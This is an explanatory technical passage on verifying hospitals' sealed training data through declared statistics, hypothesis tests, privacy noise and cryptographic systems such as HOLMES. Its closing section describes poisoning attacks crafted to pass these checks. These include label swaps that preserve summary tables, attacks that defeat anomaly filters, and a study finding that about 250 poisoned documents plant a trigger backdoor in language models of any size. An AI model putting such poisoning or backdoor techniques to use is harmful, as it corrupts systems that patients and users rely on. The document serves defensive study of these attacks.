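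The statistics are still useful because people can judge them. Nobody can tell from a file's hash that its weights are in pounds, but a declared mean weight of 176 kilograms looks wrong to anyone at hospitals A and C, even if the enclave recomputes 176 and reports a match.

Statistics can also reveal faults that occur before or after hashing. *Dataset Preparation*, from the European Genomic Data Infrastructure (GDI) project, describes a submission tool that checks a contributor's files, converts them to Parquet, packages them and then encrypts the package. If a hospital used a similar process and hashed the final package, the hashed data would include any conversion error, and every later hash would match. The hash would also match if the loading code misread a correct file after decryption, because the hash covers the file's bytes, not the numbers the program extracts from them.

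Suppose the conversion writes 999 wherever a glucose value is missing. Because 999 is within the hospitals' permitted range of 20 to 1,000, it passes a range check. If 5% of the values were missing and the rest average 110, the mean rises to 154 and the missing-value rate falls to zero. Both figures differ from the declared ones, which the hospital computed before the conversion.

The errors this check can catch therefore depend on when the hospital computes its declaration. Suppose hospital B's database stores weights in kilograms, but its export script converts them to pounds. A range check passes about 97% of the wrong values. If B computes the declared mean from the database, it declares 80, the enclave computes 176.4, and the file fails. If B computes the mean from the exported file, both figures are 176.4 and the file passes, so only a person or a comparison with other data can find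 the mistake. An honest hospital should compute its declaration as early as possible, preferably with different software from the export script, so that one bug is less likely to affect both figures.

Legitimate preparation can change statistics that were calculated early. If the hospitals agreed to drop incomplete rows, for example, the row count will fall. The hospital can declare figures from before and after such a step, along with the number of rows it expects to lose. Statistics are convenient for checking data after other conversions. Converting a CSV file to Parquet or reordering its rows changes its hash but leaves every count, mean and quantile the same, apart from tiny rounding differences.

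### Adding noise to a declaration

A declaration that other hospitals can read may reveal something about individual patients. The minimum and maximum weight are each one patient's exact weight. Exact means can also reveal a patient's weight if hospital A declares one for 20,000 patients and another for the remaining 19,999 after one withdraws consent. Anyone who reads both can multiply each mean by its count and subtract to get the withdrawn patient's weight.

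Rounding the mean to 0.1 kilograms would stop this calculation, but it provides no general privacy guarantee when a hospital publishes many figures. Differential privacy provides one by adding random noise. It requires that changing one patient's row changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the hospital chooses ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11.

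For a mean, the hospital can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the noise, b, depends on how far one patient could move the mean. The permitted weights span 220 kilograms, so changing one of the 20,000 rows can move the mean by at most 220/20,000, or 0.011 kilograms. The calculation is then:

- b = 0.011 / 0.1 = 0.11 kg
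- The probability that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/b).
- For a false-alarm rate of 1%, t = b × ln(100) = 0.11 × 4.6, or about 0.5 kg.

The enclave should therefore accept a mean within about 0.5 kilograms of the declared one. An honest hospital will fail this test once in a hundred times because of its own noise. If the whole file is in pounds, the mean differs by 96 kilograms, so the test catches it. If one ward's 200 rows are in pounds, the mean shifts by 0.96 kilograms, which is also above the limit. But 50 such rows shift it by only 0.24 kilograms, which the test would usually miss.

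This calculation works only if every weight is within the permitted range, so the hospital needs to run its range check, or clip its values, before computing the declaration.

Publishing more figures requires more noise for the same protection. If the hospital divides a total ε of 0.1 equally among 20 means like this one, each gets 0.005. The noise scale then rises to 2.2 kilograms and the 1% limit to about 10 kilograms. With 20 separate tests at that limit, an honest hospital would fail at least one about 18% of the time. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% would require a limit of about 17 kilograms.

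Histograms need less noise because changing one patient's weight can only move that patient from one bar to another, so at most two counts change by one each, however many bars there are. With the full ε of 0.1, noise with a scale of 20 patients per bar protects the whole histogram. The same noise would protect all four cells of the table of sex and readmission. Noise distorts statistics for small groups the most. The mean weight of 100 patients with a rare diagnosis would need noise with a scale of 22 kilograms, which would make the mean nearly useless.

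The hospital can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by publishing a noisy declaration, sealing an exact one with the data, and committing to both. The enclave compares the exact figures with the recomputed ones, allowing only a tiny tolerance for rounding. It must also confirm that the public figures equal the exact ones plus the noise, and that the noise came from a random seed the hospital couldn't choose. Otherwise, hospital B could choose noise of −96 kilograms to make an abnormal mean look normal.

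### Registered statistics in medical projects

Medical researchers already collect statistics of this kind, though not always to check the data against them. MedPerf is an MLCommons platform for testing medical AI models at hospitals without moving the patient records. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes its data-preparation program, which converts the hospital's data into the agreed format, checks the converted data for anomalies and corruption, and computes statistics. The hospital sees these statistics and, if it consents, uploads them to a central server to register the dataset.

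The platform now supports training too. In the *Hands-on Tutorial for Federated Training with Nvidia Flare*, a data owner registers a dataset, prepares it and marks it as ready, which also submits the statistics. The owner then asks to join the experiment and starts training. The tutorial suggests that the organiser could use the statistics when analysing the results, but none of its steps recomputes them before training. The statistics could therefore help explain why a model did badly at one hospital, but they can't show that a file changed after registration. They come from the converted data, so they would match it even if the conversion was faulty, and someone would have to notice that the figures looked wrong to catch the fault.

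MLCommons (2026) reports that hospitals in earlier studies sometimes had different types of input data than the preparation program expected, or misunderstood the instructions for running it, and the developers had to help them remotely. A newer version divides the preparation into steps, so that a hospital can restart from the one that failed, and regularly reports each hospital's progress to the organisers. In a study of brain scans taken after tumour surgery, the program waits while someone at the hospital reviews the computer-generated tumour outlines and corrects any errors. In sealed training, a hospital could do the same before it commits to its data, but no one could look at the outlines in the enclave afterwards.

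MedPerf also has a version that runs on protected hardware in Google's cloud. IT Brief New Zealand reports that it uses Intel TDX and Nvidia's H100 processors, and proves that approved code is running before it makes patient data available. This version is for testing models, but the same setup could in principle run the preparation program's checks and compare its statistics with earlier ones.

EUCAIM's *Data Preparation process*, the guide for contributors to a European collection of cancer images, requires contributors to register a description of their dataset in a public catalogue but makes even the first-level quality check optional. The catalogue may therefore contain descriptions that no program has compared with the images.

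### Testing claims without an enclave

Where no enclave can read the records, checking a declaration becomes much harder. Liu, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Proof-of-Data*, designed a system for federated learning in which participants earn rewards for the data they contribute, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Each participant claims a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, for every feature in its data. It then proves the claim to a server with help from a second machine, roughly as follows:

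1. The participant splits each value into two random-looking shares, one for each machine.
2. It arranges one set of shares in a square grid and sends the system a hash of every row and column. For 20,000 values, this takes 284 hashes.
3. The system divides the feature's range into intervals and calculates the average that the claimed curve implies for each interval.
4. The participant supplies sample values from each interval, as shares, and the system compares their average with the expected one.
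5. To prove that a sampled value was in the original data, the participant supplies the other shares in its row and column, so that the system can check their hashes.

The grid is a commitment that prevents the participant from inventing convenient values once it knows which ones the system requests. But the comparison appears weak, because an average within a narrow interval can't be far from the middle of that interval, so it depends little on the overall distribution. Suppose a hospital claims a mean weight of 80 kilograms with a standard deviation of 18, but the true mean is 100. Between 80 and 90 kilograms, the claimed curve gives an average of 84.9 and the true one 85.4. An error of 20 kilograms in the claimed mean changes this average by only half a kilogram. Counting how many values fall in each interval would reveal far more.

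The system also tests each feature separately, so it would miss the hospital's sorted weight column. A bell curve suits adult weights fairly well but can't describe a readmission label that is always 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues tested the whole system with 4,000 simulated participants and a large image dataset, and reported the model's accuracy and the fairness of the rewards. They didn't report how often the data check accepted false claims or rejected true ones. They also found that the system can't resist participants who submit redundant data.

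A company selling a model might instead need to prove that its training data meet a buyer's or regulator's requirement, for example that half the records describe women. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to do this without showing the records to the buyer or regulator.

The method that needs the least computation examines only the finished model. The verifier trains 1,000 models on its own data with different proportions of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the required proportion from the numbers in a model's first layer. On US census data, with false acceptances limited to 5%, the classifier recognised every model that met a requirement of no women or only women. When the requirement was 50%, it recognised only 13% of the models that met it, even though the test also counted 40% and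 60% as correct. A dishonest company could also fool the classifier by making small changes to the model's first layer. Training the classifier on altered models helped, but for some proportions in the census data it still accepted about a third of them.

The cryptographic method made no errors. The company splits its training data into shares for two independent servers, which jointly count the records, compare the proportion with the requirement and train the model. The method assumes that the servers follow the rules and don't pool their shares. The company can't act as one of the servers, because it could turn a failure into a pass by flipping its share of the one-bit result. The comparison used about 0.01 gigabytes of communication. Training the model the same way, to prove that it came from the checked data, took 18 to 35 minutes and used 229 to 1,438 gigabytes.

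Duddu and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid that examines the finished model first and uses cryptography only for some cases. A company that fails the first test can appeal to the cryptographic one. Alternatively, the verifier can set the first test so that it rarely rejects an honest company, then use cryptography to check a random sample of those that pass. Either version takes fewer resources than using cryptography for everyone. They also mention HOLMES, an earlier system that combines cryptography with statistical tests of several parties' data.

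They chose not to use enclaves because requiring everyone to have the hardware could hinder adoption, and because side-channel attacks can extract secrets from signs such as memory access patterns. In sealed training, the hospitals have already accepted the hardware and its risks. The enclave can count the women in the file directly in a fraction of a second, without guessing from the model, and it can train on the same rows without sending hundreds of gigabytes between servers.

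## How large a corruption a statistical comparison can detect

Hospital B's declared and recomputed mean weights come from the same 20,000 rows, so comparing them involves no sampling error. A single row recorded in pounds shifts the mean by about 0.005 kilograms, which is enough to make the exact comparison fail.

If hospital B computed its declared statistics from the faulty file, only a comparison with other data can reveal the mistake, and the other hospitals treat different patients. Even if hospitals A and B drew their patients from the same population, their mean weights would differ by chance. For a field with standard deviation σ, the difference between two means of n rows each has a standard error, or typical chance error, of σ√(2/n). With a standard deviation of 18 kilograms and 20,000 rows per hospital, the standard error is 0.18 kilograms, far more than a single row recorded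 in pounds would shift the mean.

### False alarms and power

Before running a statistical test on the difference, the hospitals choose how often they will accept a false alarm, which is a failure when nothing is wrong. At the usual rate of 5%, the test fails if the means differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, or 0.35 kilograms, because chance alone produces a larger difference only one time in 20. Many programs instead report a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The test then fails if the p-value is below 0.05.

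Power is the probability that the test detects a particular fault when it is present. If a fault raises B's mean by 0.35 kilograms, the observed difference is about equally likely to fall above or below the limit, so the power is 50%. A shift of 0.50 kilograms, or 2.8 standard errors, gives a power of 80%. Raising the limit to 0.46 kilograms reduces the false alarm rate to 1%, but lowers the power against a 0.50-kilogram shift to 59%.

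### Tests for means, spreads and counts

The z-test compares two means when the standard deviations are known, as in the example above. The t-test is used when they must be estimated from the data. With 20,000 rows per hospital, the two tests give practically identical results.

The F-test compares spreads by dividing one variance (the square of the standard deviation) by the other. Suppose hospital B has only 1,000 patients and the faulty scales described earlier, which stop at 100 kilograms. A z-test against another 1,000 patients would usually miss the small fall in mean weight, but an F-test would usually detect the 21% fall in variance. However, the F-test assumes that the values follow a bell curve. Blood glucose has a long upper tail, so an F-test on glucose could raise many more false alarms than intended.

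Pearson's chi-squared test compares counts. For each category, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. If 15% of patients return nationally, the hospitals would expect 3,000 readmissions in 20,000 rows. A file with 3,200 gives

200²/3,000 + 200²/17,000 = 15.7

The limit for two categories is 3.84 at a 5% false-alarm rate, so the file fails. A file with 3,080 readmissions gives 2.5 and passes. The test also works on combinations of fields, such as sex and readmission together, which the other three tests can't examine directly.

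### The smallest detectable share of bad rows

Suppose a share f of hospital B's rows have values that are too high by d. B's mean then rises by f × d. To detect this with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, the rise must be at least 2.8 standard errors, so the smallest detectable share is

f = 2.8 × σ√(2/n) / d

The table applies this formula to four faults, assuming that the hospitals' data would otherwise differ only by chance:

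| Fault | Change per affected row | Detectable share, 20,000 rows per hospital | Detectable share, 1 million rows per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some patients are weighed in heavy clothes | 1 kg | 50% | 7% |
| One ward's scale reads too high | 5 kg | 10% | 1.4% |
| Some weights are in pounds | 96 kg on average | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Some readmission labels change from 1 to 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.14% |

A z-test can detect about 105 rows recorded in pounds instead of kilograms among 20,000, but it can miss thousands of rows that are off by 1 kilogram. Detecting a share half as large requires four times as many rows in total.

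The formula also assumes that the errors all go in the same direction. If 1,000 of B's weights are 20 kilograms too high and another 1,000 are 20 kilograms too low, the mean stays the same and the z-test doesn't detect the errors. The variance rises by 12%, so an F-test would detect them.

### HOLMES

Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues (2023) built *HOLMES*, a system for running these tests when no enclave or other trusted machine can read everyone's data. The usual alternative is secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. It is slow because every party takes part in every step. Chang and colleagues observed that most of the work in a statistical test involves only one party's data, so each party can compute its own mean or histogram and prove to the others that it did so correctly.

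HOLMES does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove a mean, for example, a party supplies the figure and proves that multiplying it by the number of rows gives the sum of the hidden values, apart from rounding. The procedure has five steps:

1. Every party loads its data into both the joint computation and the proof system, which commits it to those data.
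2. The parties reveal which tests they want to run. Each can choose its own tests.
3. Each party shows that it loaded the same data into both systems.
4. Each pair of parties exchanges proofs of the statistics that the tests need.
5. For tests that involve several parties' data, the parties use multiparty computation for the last few operations, such as subtracting two means and comparing the result with the limit.

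Loading the data first, like the hospitals' commitments, prevents a party from changing its data after seeing the tests, even if it pretends to lose its connection and asks to start again.

The third step uses a random number β, which the parties generate together after loading. The party whose data they are checking has already chosen a secret random number r. From its values x₁ to x_N, the parties compute

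r + x₁β + x₂β² + … + x_Nβᴺ

The parties then check that the copy of the data in the proof system gives the same result. If even one value differs between the copies, the results will almost certainly differ. The number r hides the data. Even if all parties but one collude and break the rules of HOLMES, they can't read the honest party's data or fake a proof, but they can still load false data that pass the tests.

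Tests on several fields at once need another method. Combining age, job, marital status and education in a bank's records gives 37,500 categories. To hide which category a customer belongs to, a simple cryptographic program has to update all 37,500 counters for every customer. Chang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 100,000 seconds, or more than a day.

HOLMES instead assigns each category a list of 200 pseudorandom signs, each +1 or −1, and keeps 200 running totals. For each customer, it adds the signs of that customer's category to the totals. It then compares the totals with those the expected distribution would give. The sum of the squared differences closely approximates the result of comparing all 37,500 counts. This version of the chi-squared test doesn't divide by the expected counts, so errors in rare categories affect the result less than in Pearson's version.

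### An experiment with very small errors

To measure how much corruption the tests detect, Chang and colleagues drew 40,000 values from a bell curve with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 10. They split the values randomly into an honest half and a corrupted half, then changed randomly selected values in the corrupted half until each test failed. They added 1 to each selected value for the z-test and t-test, and added or subtracted 1 for the F-test and chi-squared tests.

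| Test | Share of the corrupted half changed when the test failed |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared | About 5% |
| z and t | About 10% |
| F | About 13% |

The formula for the detectable share predicts a higher figure for the z-test and t-test. HOLMES runs both as one-sided tests, which fail only if the first mean is too high. The limit is 1.645 standard errors for large datasets, and the standard error here is 10 × √(2/20,000), or 0.1. If the halves start with equal means, the tests should fail when the corrupted half's mean has risen by 0.16, which means changing 16% of the values.

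Chance could easily explain the gap between 16% and 10%. The two halves won't start with exactly equal means, and a typical starting difference of 0.1 has the same effect as changing 10% of the values. The test fails at 10% if the corrupted half starts 0.065 higher, and it would start at least that much higher in about a quarter of random splits. In instructions for repeating the experiment, Chang and colleagues note that the starting p-values vary and that the tests fail in this order only on average. The values also had to be positive, and if the experiment discarded negative ones, the standard deviation would be about 9 and the predicted share about 15%.

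The F-test figure depends on which direction the values moved. If the direction was random, changing every value would raise the variance by only 1%, too little to fail the test, which takes a rise of about 2.3%. If every change moved a value away from the mean, the test should fail once about 14% of the values have changed, close to the reported 13%. The corruption therefore probably moved values away from the mean.

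The formula doesn't cover the chi-squared test, which here compared counts in 35 bands. Chang and colleagues also took the expected counts from the dataset itself and ignored the honest half, so the 5% figure may not apply to a comparison between two hospitals.

Repeating the experiment on real telemarketing records from a bank gave broadly similar results. With these records, the p-values of some tests could rise at first, because if the uncorrupted half happens to have the higher mean, adding 1 to values in the corrupted half initially brings the two means closer together.

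Each change in these experiments was very small, only a tenth of a standard deviation in the simulated data. With changes of 10 instead of 1, the data would fail the z-test when about 1.6% of the values were changed. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that structured errors in only around 5% of the data severely worsened models' performance, much more than random errors did. Whether a test detects such errors depends on how far they move the statistic it measures, which can be unrelated to how much they harm the model.

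### The cost with and without an enclave

Chang and colleagues timed HOLMES on the bank records, with two parties each supplying 41,188 rows of 21 fields. Testing all 82,376 rows took 29 seconds on two machines with 36 processor cores each. The test on age, job, marital status and education took 22.3 seconds, the range checks took 5.4, and the mean, variance and t-test for call duration took 0.12. Running all the tests as a multiparty computation would have taken 77 to 264 times as long, depending on the number of parties.

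An enclave can run the same tests by reading the rows directly. The table has about 1.7 million values, and comparing each with its two limits should take about a hundredth of a second. For the four-field test, the enclave could update all 37,500 counters for every row, so that no one could learn anything about the customers from its memory accesses. That would take about 3 billion updates, or a few seconds.

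The 29 seconds are still a short wait for parties that don't want to trust protected hardware. HOLMES can also test a random subset of the rows, chosen after everyone has loaded their data. But testing a quarter of the rows doubles the smallest detectable share of bad rows.

### Running many tests

With a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, a hundred independent tests on a good file raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The three hospitals could easily run that many. Testing each of the six fields and each of the 15 pairs of fields takes 21 tests, and repeating them for each of the three pairs of hospitals takes 63. These tests aren't fully independent, but if a single failure means rejection, honest hospitals will rarely pass.

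The simplest correction is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With a hundred tests, the rate for each is 0.05%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. The limit for each test rises from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors, and the smallest detectable share of bad rows rises by about half. A z-test on weight would then need about 160 rows in pounds, instead of 105, to detect the error.

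*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem at Meta, with much larger datasets. Some of Meta's models use tens of thousands of fields. Its engineers used to receive an alert whenever the share of filled entries in a field fell by more than 30%, but there were so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. The paper also reports that Google's engineers found that alerts based on differences between distributions raised too many false alarms, especially in datasets with many fields.

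Shankar and colleagues' method, GATE, groups related fields and looks for unusual changes in each group. It also compares each day's data with several earlier days separately, so that an ordinary weekend doesn't look like a fault. On data from Instagram, the share of GATE's alarms that were correct was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The hospitals could group related fields too, but if they train only once, they have no earlier datasets to compare against.

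Running fewer tests would help if the hospitals knew which ones mattered. But HOLMES's users have to choose the tests themselves, and Chang and colleagues know of no systematic way to work out which tests an application needs.

### Honest differences between hospitals

More data makes a test more sensitive to harmless differences as well as to faults. Suppose hospital B weighs its patients with their shoes on, which adds half a kilogram to its mean. With 20,000 rows per hospital, a z-test at a 5% false-alarm rate fails B's file 79% of the time. With a million rows each, the test fails any file whose mean differs by more than 50 grams, so B's file fails practically every time. The hospitals' patients will also differ in age, income and illness, so at this size nearly every test will find a real difference that has nothing to do with corruption.

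These tests check whether two populations are exactly equal, and the hospitals already know that theirs aren't. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) note in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* that statisticians have long criticised tests of exact equality for this reason.

The hospitals can instead agree on how large a difference they will tolerate. If they allow mean weights to differ by 3 kilograms, a hospital should fail the test only when the observed difference exceeds 3 kilograms by more than chance would explain. The limit is 3 + 1.645 × 0.18, or 3.3 kilograms, with 20,000 rows each, and 3.04 kilograms with a million rows each. An honest hospital within the tolerance then has at most about a 5% chance of failing, however much data it supplies.

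However, a tolerance also lets some corruption go undetected. If the hospitals' true means are equal, at least 3% of B's weights must be in pounds before the difference in means exceeds the 3-kilogram tolerance. If B's patients are really 3 kilograms lighter than A's on average, the share doubles to 6%, because the first errors bring the two means closer together. Collecting more rows doesn't reduce these percentages. The tolerance should therefore be no wider than necessary, and the hospitals could base it on published differences between similar hospitals.

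Tolerances can apply to whole distributions too. Google Cloud's *The ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW function* describes a tool that compares a model's training data with the data it later receives. For each category field, the tool can report the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference in any category's share. If 15% of A's patients and 17% of B's have the same diagnosis code, and no other code differs by more, the distance is 0.02. For numeric fields, it reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also measures how much two distributions differ. Unlike a p-value, neither measure moves steadily towards the threshold for failing the check as the number of rows grows.

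Testing with a tolerance can require far more data when there are many categories. Canonne and colleagues found that, with n categories and a known reference distribution, the number of samples needed to distinguish an exact match from a large difference grows in proportion to √n. The number needed to distinguish a small difference from one twice as large grows in proportion to n/log n. For the 4-million-cell table of all six hospital fields, ignoring constant factors, these tasks would need about 2,000 and 260,000 rows respectively. Each hospital has 20,000 rows, so the hospitals would do better to apply tolerances to small tables with broad categories.

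### What a verdict reveals

A series of verdicts can reveal an exact figure about the hidden data, even though each verdict reveals only a little. Chang and colleagues give the example of a medical study in which a drug's mean efficacy is secret. A dishonest participant could ask whether the mean is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until a test passes, which takes at most 100 tests. A participant who can ask whether the mean is above a chosen value can halve the possible range each time and find the answer in seven questions. Finding hospital A's mean weight to within 0.1 kilograms would take 12 such questions, since the permitted range has about 2,200 steps of that size.

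Chang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tests or allowing only those on an agreed list. For instance, testing whether a mean age is below 150 reveals nothing sensitive. In sealed training, the agreed code can contain the full list of tests, but the hospitals also need to limit resubmissions, because each new file that B compares with A's is effectively another test.

Borderline results are especially hard to keep private. *Two Party Distribution Testing* (Andoni, Malkin and Shekel Nosatzki, 2018) studies how two parties can find out whether their data come from the same distribution or from clearly different ones, without learning anything else. If the distributions differ only slightly, neither answer is right, and the result can depend on which samples the parties happen to hold. Andoni and colleagues argue that some leakage is unavoidable in this case, and their definition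 of security allows at most one bit to leak.

Without an enclave, it can be impossible to reveal only a single verdict. In *Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, Kurri, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) considered many clients who each hold one observation and send a message to a central server. The server should learn which of two groups the underlying distribution belongs to, and almost nothing else about it. They proved that this can't be done in general, even when each observation is a coin toss, unless the clients share a secret key that the server doesn't know.

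A one-bit key is enough in simple cases. Suppose the server has to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time. The clients all report their tosses correctly if the secret key is 0 and reverse them if it is 1. The server can still determine whether the coin is fair, but not which way an unfair coin leans. For more complicated questions, Kurri and colleagues give a general method that needs longer keys and more communication. An enclave doesn't need such a key if its hardware keeps its memory private, because it can read all the data and release only the verdict.

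## Poisoned data made to pass the checks

Hospital B can read the agreed code and run every check on its own file before sealing it. A saboteur there can therefore keep adjusting a poisoned file until it passes. A short argument suggests that such a file will almost always exist:

1. A fixed set of checks reduces a dataset to a few results, such as counts, means and verdicts.
2. Many different datasets give the same results.
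3. Some of those datasets would train a model that behaves differently.

If all three premises are true, a pass can't rule out poisoning.

Many different datasets must produce the same check results. The permitted ranges and about 1,000 diagnosis codes allow roughly a trillion different rows, so there are about 10^240,000 possible files of 20,000 rows. If the checks produce 100 figures of ten digits each, they can give at most 10^1,000 different sets of results, so each set matches about 10^239,000 files on average. Treating files that differ only in row order as the same file still leaves more than 10^160,000.

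A hash does tell different files apart in practice, but if B poisoned its file before committing to it, the hashes will still match.

Whether the different datasets train different models depends on the data and on the type of model, so that premise needs examples.

### Same statistics, different data

The Datasaurus, a dataset by Alberto Cairo, has ordinary summary statistics but forms a picture of a dinosaur when plotted. *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (Matejka and Fitzmaurice, 2017) used it to generate other datasets, including ones shaped like a star and a circle. The program repeatedly moved points by small amounts and kept only moves that left the statistics unchanged to two decimal places. All the datasets have horizontal and vertical means of 54.26 and 47.83, standard deviations of 16.76 and 26.93, and a correlation of −0.06. According to OpenIntro's *Summary Statistics and the Datasaurus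 Dozen*, they have the same number of points, so a declared record count would match too.

Other summary figures have the same weakness. Matejka and Fitzmaurice generated very different datasets with the same medians, interquartile ranges and rank correlation, and others with identical box plots. More detailed statistics leave less room for change. When they required the whole distribution of each field to stay close to the original, the new dataset looked much like the old one.

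A straight line fitted by least squares would be nearly the same for every Datasaurus dataset, and OpenIntro reports almost identical slopes. The means, standard deviations and correlation determine such a line, so a saboteur who preserved those figures would leave it unchanged. Hospitals that wanted only this line could compute it from their declared statistics without sharing any rows. But a more flexible model, which can predict a different value in each region, would learn different patterns from the dinosaur and the star.

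Groups within a dataset can also change while the overall figures stay the same. In another of Matejka and Fitzmaurice's examples, two datasets have an overall correlation of 0.81, but one consists of groups that each have a strong negative correlation. A model that took the groups into account would predict opposite trends from the two datasets.

### Exchanged labels

Suppose someone at hospital B changes 100 readmission labels from 1 to 0 and another 100 from 0 to 1. The class balance is still 3,000 in 20,000. No other field changes, so every marginal distribution stays the same, and so does every joint distribution that leaves out the label. The file still conforms to the schema, every value is in range, and the number of duplicates probably hardly changes.

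Only statistics that combine the label with other fields can reveal the exchange. If the patients who lose a 1 are all women and those who gain one are all men, a table of sex and readmission is enough. But an exchange can also leave every two-field table unchanged. The next table shows one among 800 heart-failure patients at hospital B, who form four groups of 200:

| Group | Readmitted before the exchange | Readmitted after |
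|---|---|---|
| Heavy, high glucose | 80 | 30 |
| Heavy, low glucose | 60 | 110 |
| Light, high glucose | 60 | 110 |
| Light, low glucose | 70 | 20 |
| Total | 270 | 270 |

Heavy patients account for 140 readmissions both before and after the exchange, and so do patients with high glucose. The weight-readmission and glucose-readmission tables therefore stay the same. If the patients who lose a 1 have the same mix of ages and sexes as those who gain one, the remaining two-field tables don't change either.

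The trained model can still change. Suppose hospitals A and C each have the same figures that B had before the exchange. In the combined data, 38% of heavy patients with low glucose now appear to return, compared with 32% of heavy patients with high glucose. The correct rates are 30% and 40%, so a flexible model would rank the two groups in the wrong order. A logistic regression with only two additive terms, one for weight (heavy or light) and one for glucose (high or low), would not change, because its fit depends only on totals that the exchange preserves.

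### Why the hospitals can't declare every combination

A table of diagnosis, weight, glucose and readmission together would reveal this exchange. With six fields, only ten four-field tables include the label, so the hospitals could check them all using broad bands. Among heavy heart-failure patients with high glucose, hospital B's readmission rate would be 15% and hospital A's 40%. The difference is 5.6 standard errors, which would stand out even among 10,000 tests.

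The saboteur could respond by swapping labels within narrower groups, which have fewer patients and larger chance differences. The number of tables also grows quickly with the number of fields in each. Fifty fields form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four.

Privacy protection would also make such tables less useful. If a hospital published the ten four-field tables with a total ε of 0.1, each cell would need noise with a scale of 200 patients, while the exchange changes each affected cell by only 50. The hospital could avoid the noise by sealing an exact declaration with the data, but a declaration that covered every combination of exact values would be the dataset in another form.

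Testing 20 randomly chosen groups, which works well against widespread faults, doesn't solve the problem either. If the poison affects only one group in a thousand, the chance that the 20 include an affected group is about 2%.

Even a detailed declaration helps only if the hospital computed it before anyone swapped the labels. A dishonest hospital can compute every declared table from the poisoned file.

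### Poison that passed anomaly filters

Experiments with real data show that poisoned rows can do serious damage while resembling genuine ones. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) added false rows to datasets on health care, loans and property, then trained four kinds of linear regression model. One attack generated rows that matched the means and covariances (how pairs of fields vary together) of the real data. It was fast and needed little knowledge of the training process, but attacks that optimised the false rows were generally more effective. In a case study of the blood thinner warfarin, an optimised attack changed the doses of 75% of patients by an average of 93%.

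The match in the faster attack can't have included the value that the model predicts. These linear models depend on the data only through the number of rows, the means, the variances and the covariances, so an attack that preserved all of them would have had no effect. The false rows must have changed how the input fields related to the predicted value. Comparing the dataset with reliable figures for that relation from clean data would have exposed the attack, but a defender who has only the poisoned dataset doesn't have those figures.

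Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested attacks against filters that remove suspicious rows before training. The attacker could add false rows equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender then removed the most anomalous 5% of each class, using one of five measures:

- distance from the average of the row's class
- distance from that average along the line between the two class averages
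- error under a model trained on the unfiltered data
- distance from the main patterns of variation in the data
- distance from the nearest neighbouring rows

The attacks had to succeed whichever data filter the defender chose. They raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on emails from the company Enron from 3% to 24%, and raised the error rate of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 29%. The spam filter had 4,137 clean training emails, and 3% of that is only about 124 false emails.

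Koh and colleagues attribute much of this success to coordination between the false rows. A filter that looks for isolated rows won't flag a row with several similar rows around it. They also proved that, under certain conditions, an attack on two common kinds of classifier needs only two distinct rows, which the attacker can repeat many times. An exact-duplicate check would catch the copies, but the attacker could evade it by adding small random differences to them, and larger differences could get them past a near-duplicate check too.

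Hospital B would know less than the attacker in these experiments, who knew all the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. But the experiments are realistic for sealed data in assuming that nobody would inspect the data by hand, since nobody outside the hospital can inspect a sealed contribution. Because of this assumption, Koh and colleagues allowed false rows that a person might have recognised at once, such as word counts that no grammatical email could produce.

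### A fixed number or a fixed share

A percentage such as 3% may also be the wrong way to measure a threat. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and proportionally more text for the larger models. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

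Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They tried only a few simple backdoors and didn't test whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive the later safety training that commercial models receive. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

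If an attack needs the same number of poisoned rows regardless of dataset size, statistical comparisons between contributors become less useful as datasets grow. The smallest number of bad rows that a z-test can detect grows with the square root of the dataset's size. For weights recorded in pounds, that number rises from about 105 to about 740 as each hospital's data grow from 20,000 rows to a million. The test has less than 80% power to detect 250 rows with errors this large once each hospital has more than about 113,000 rows. It would miss poisoned rows chosen to leave the mean unchanged, whatever the dataset's size.

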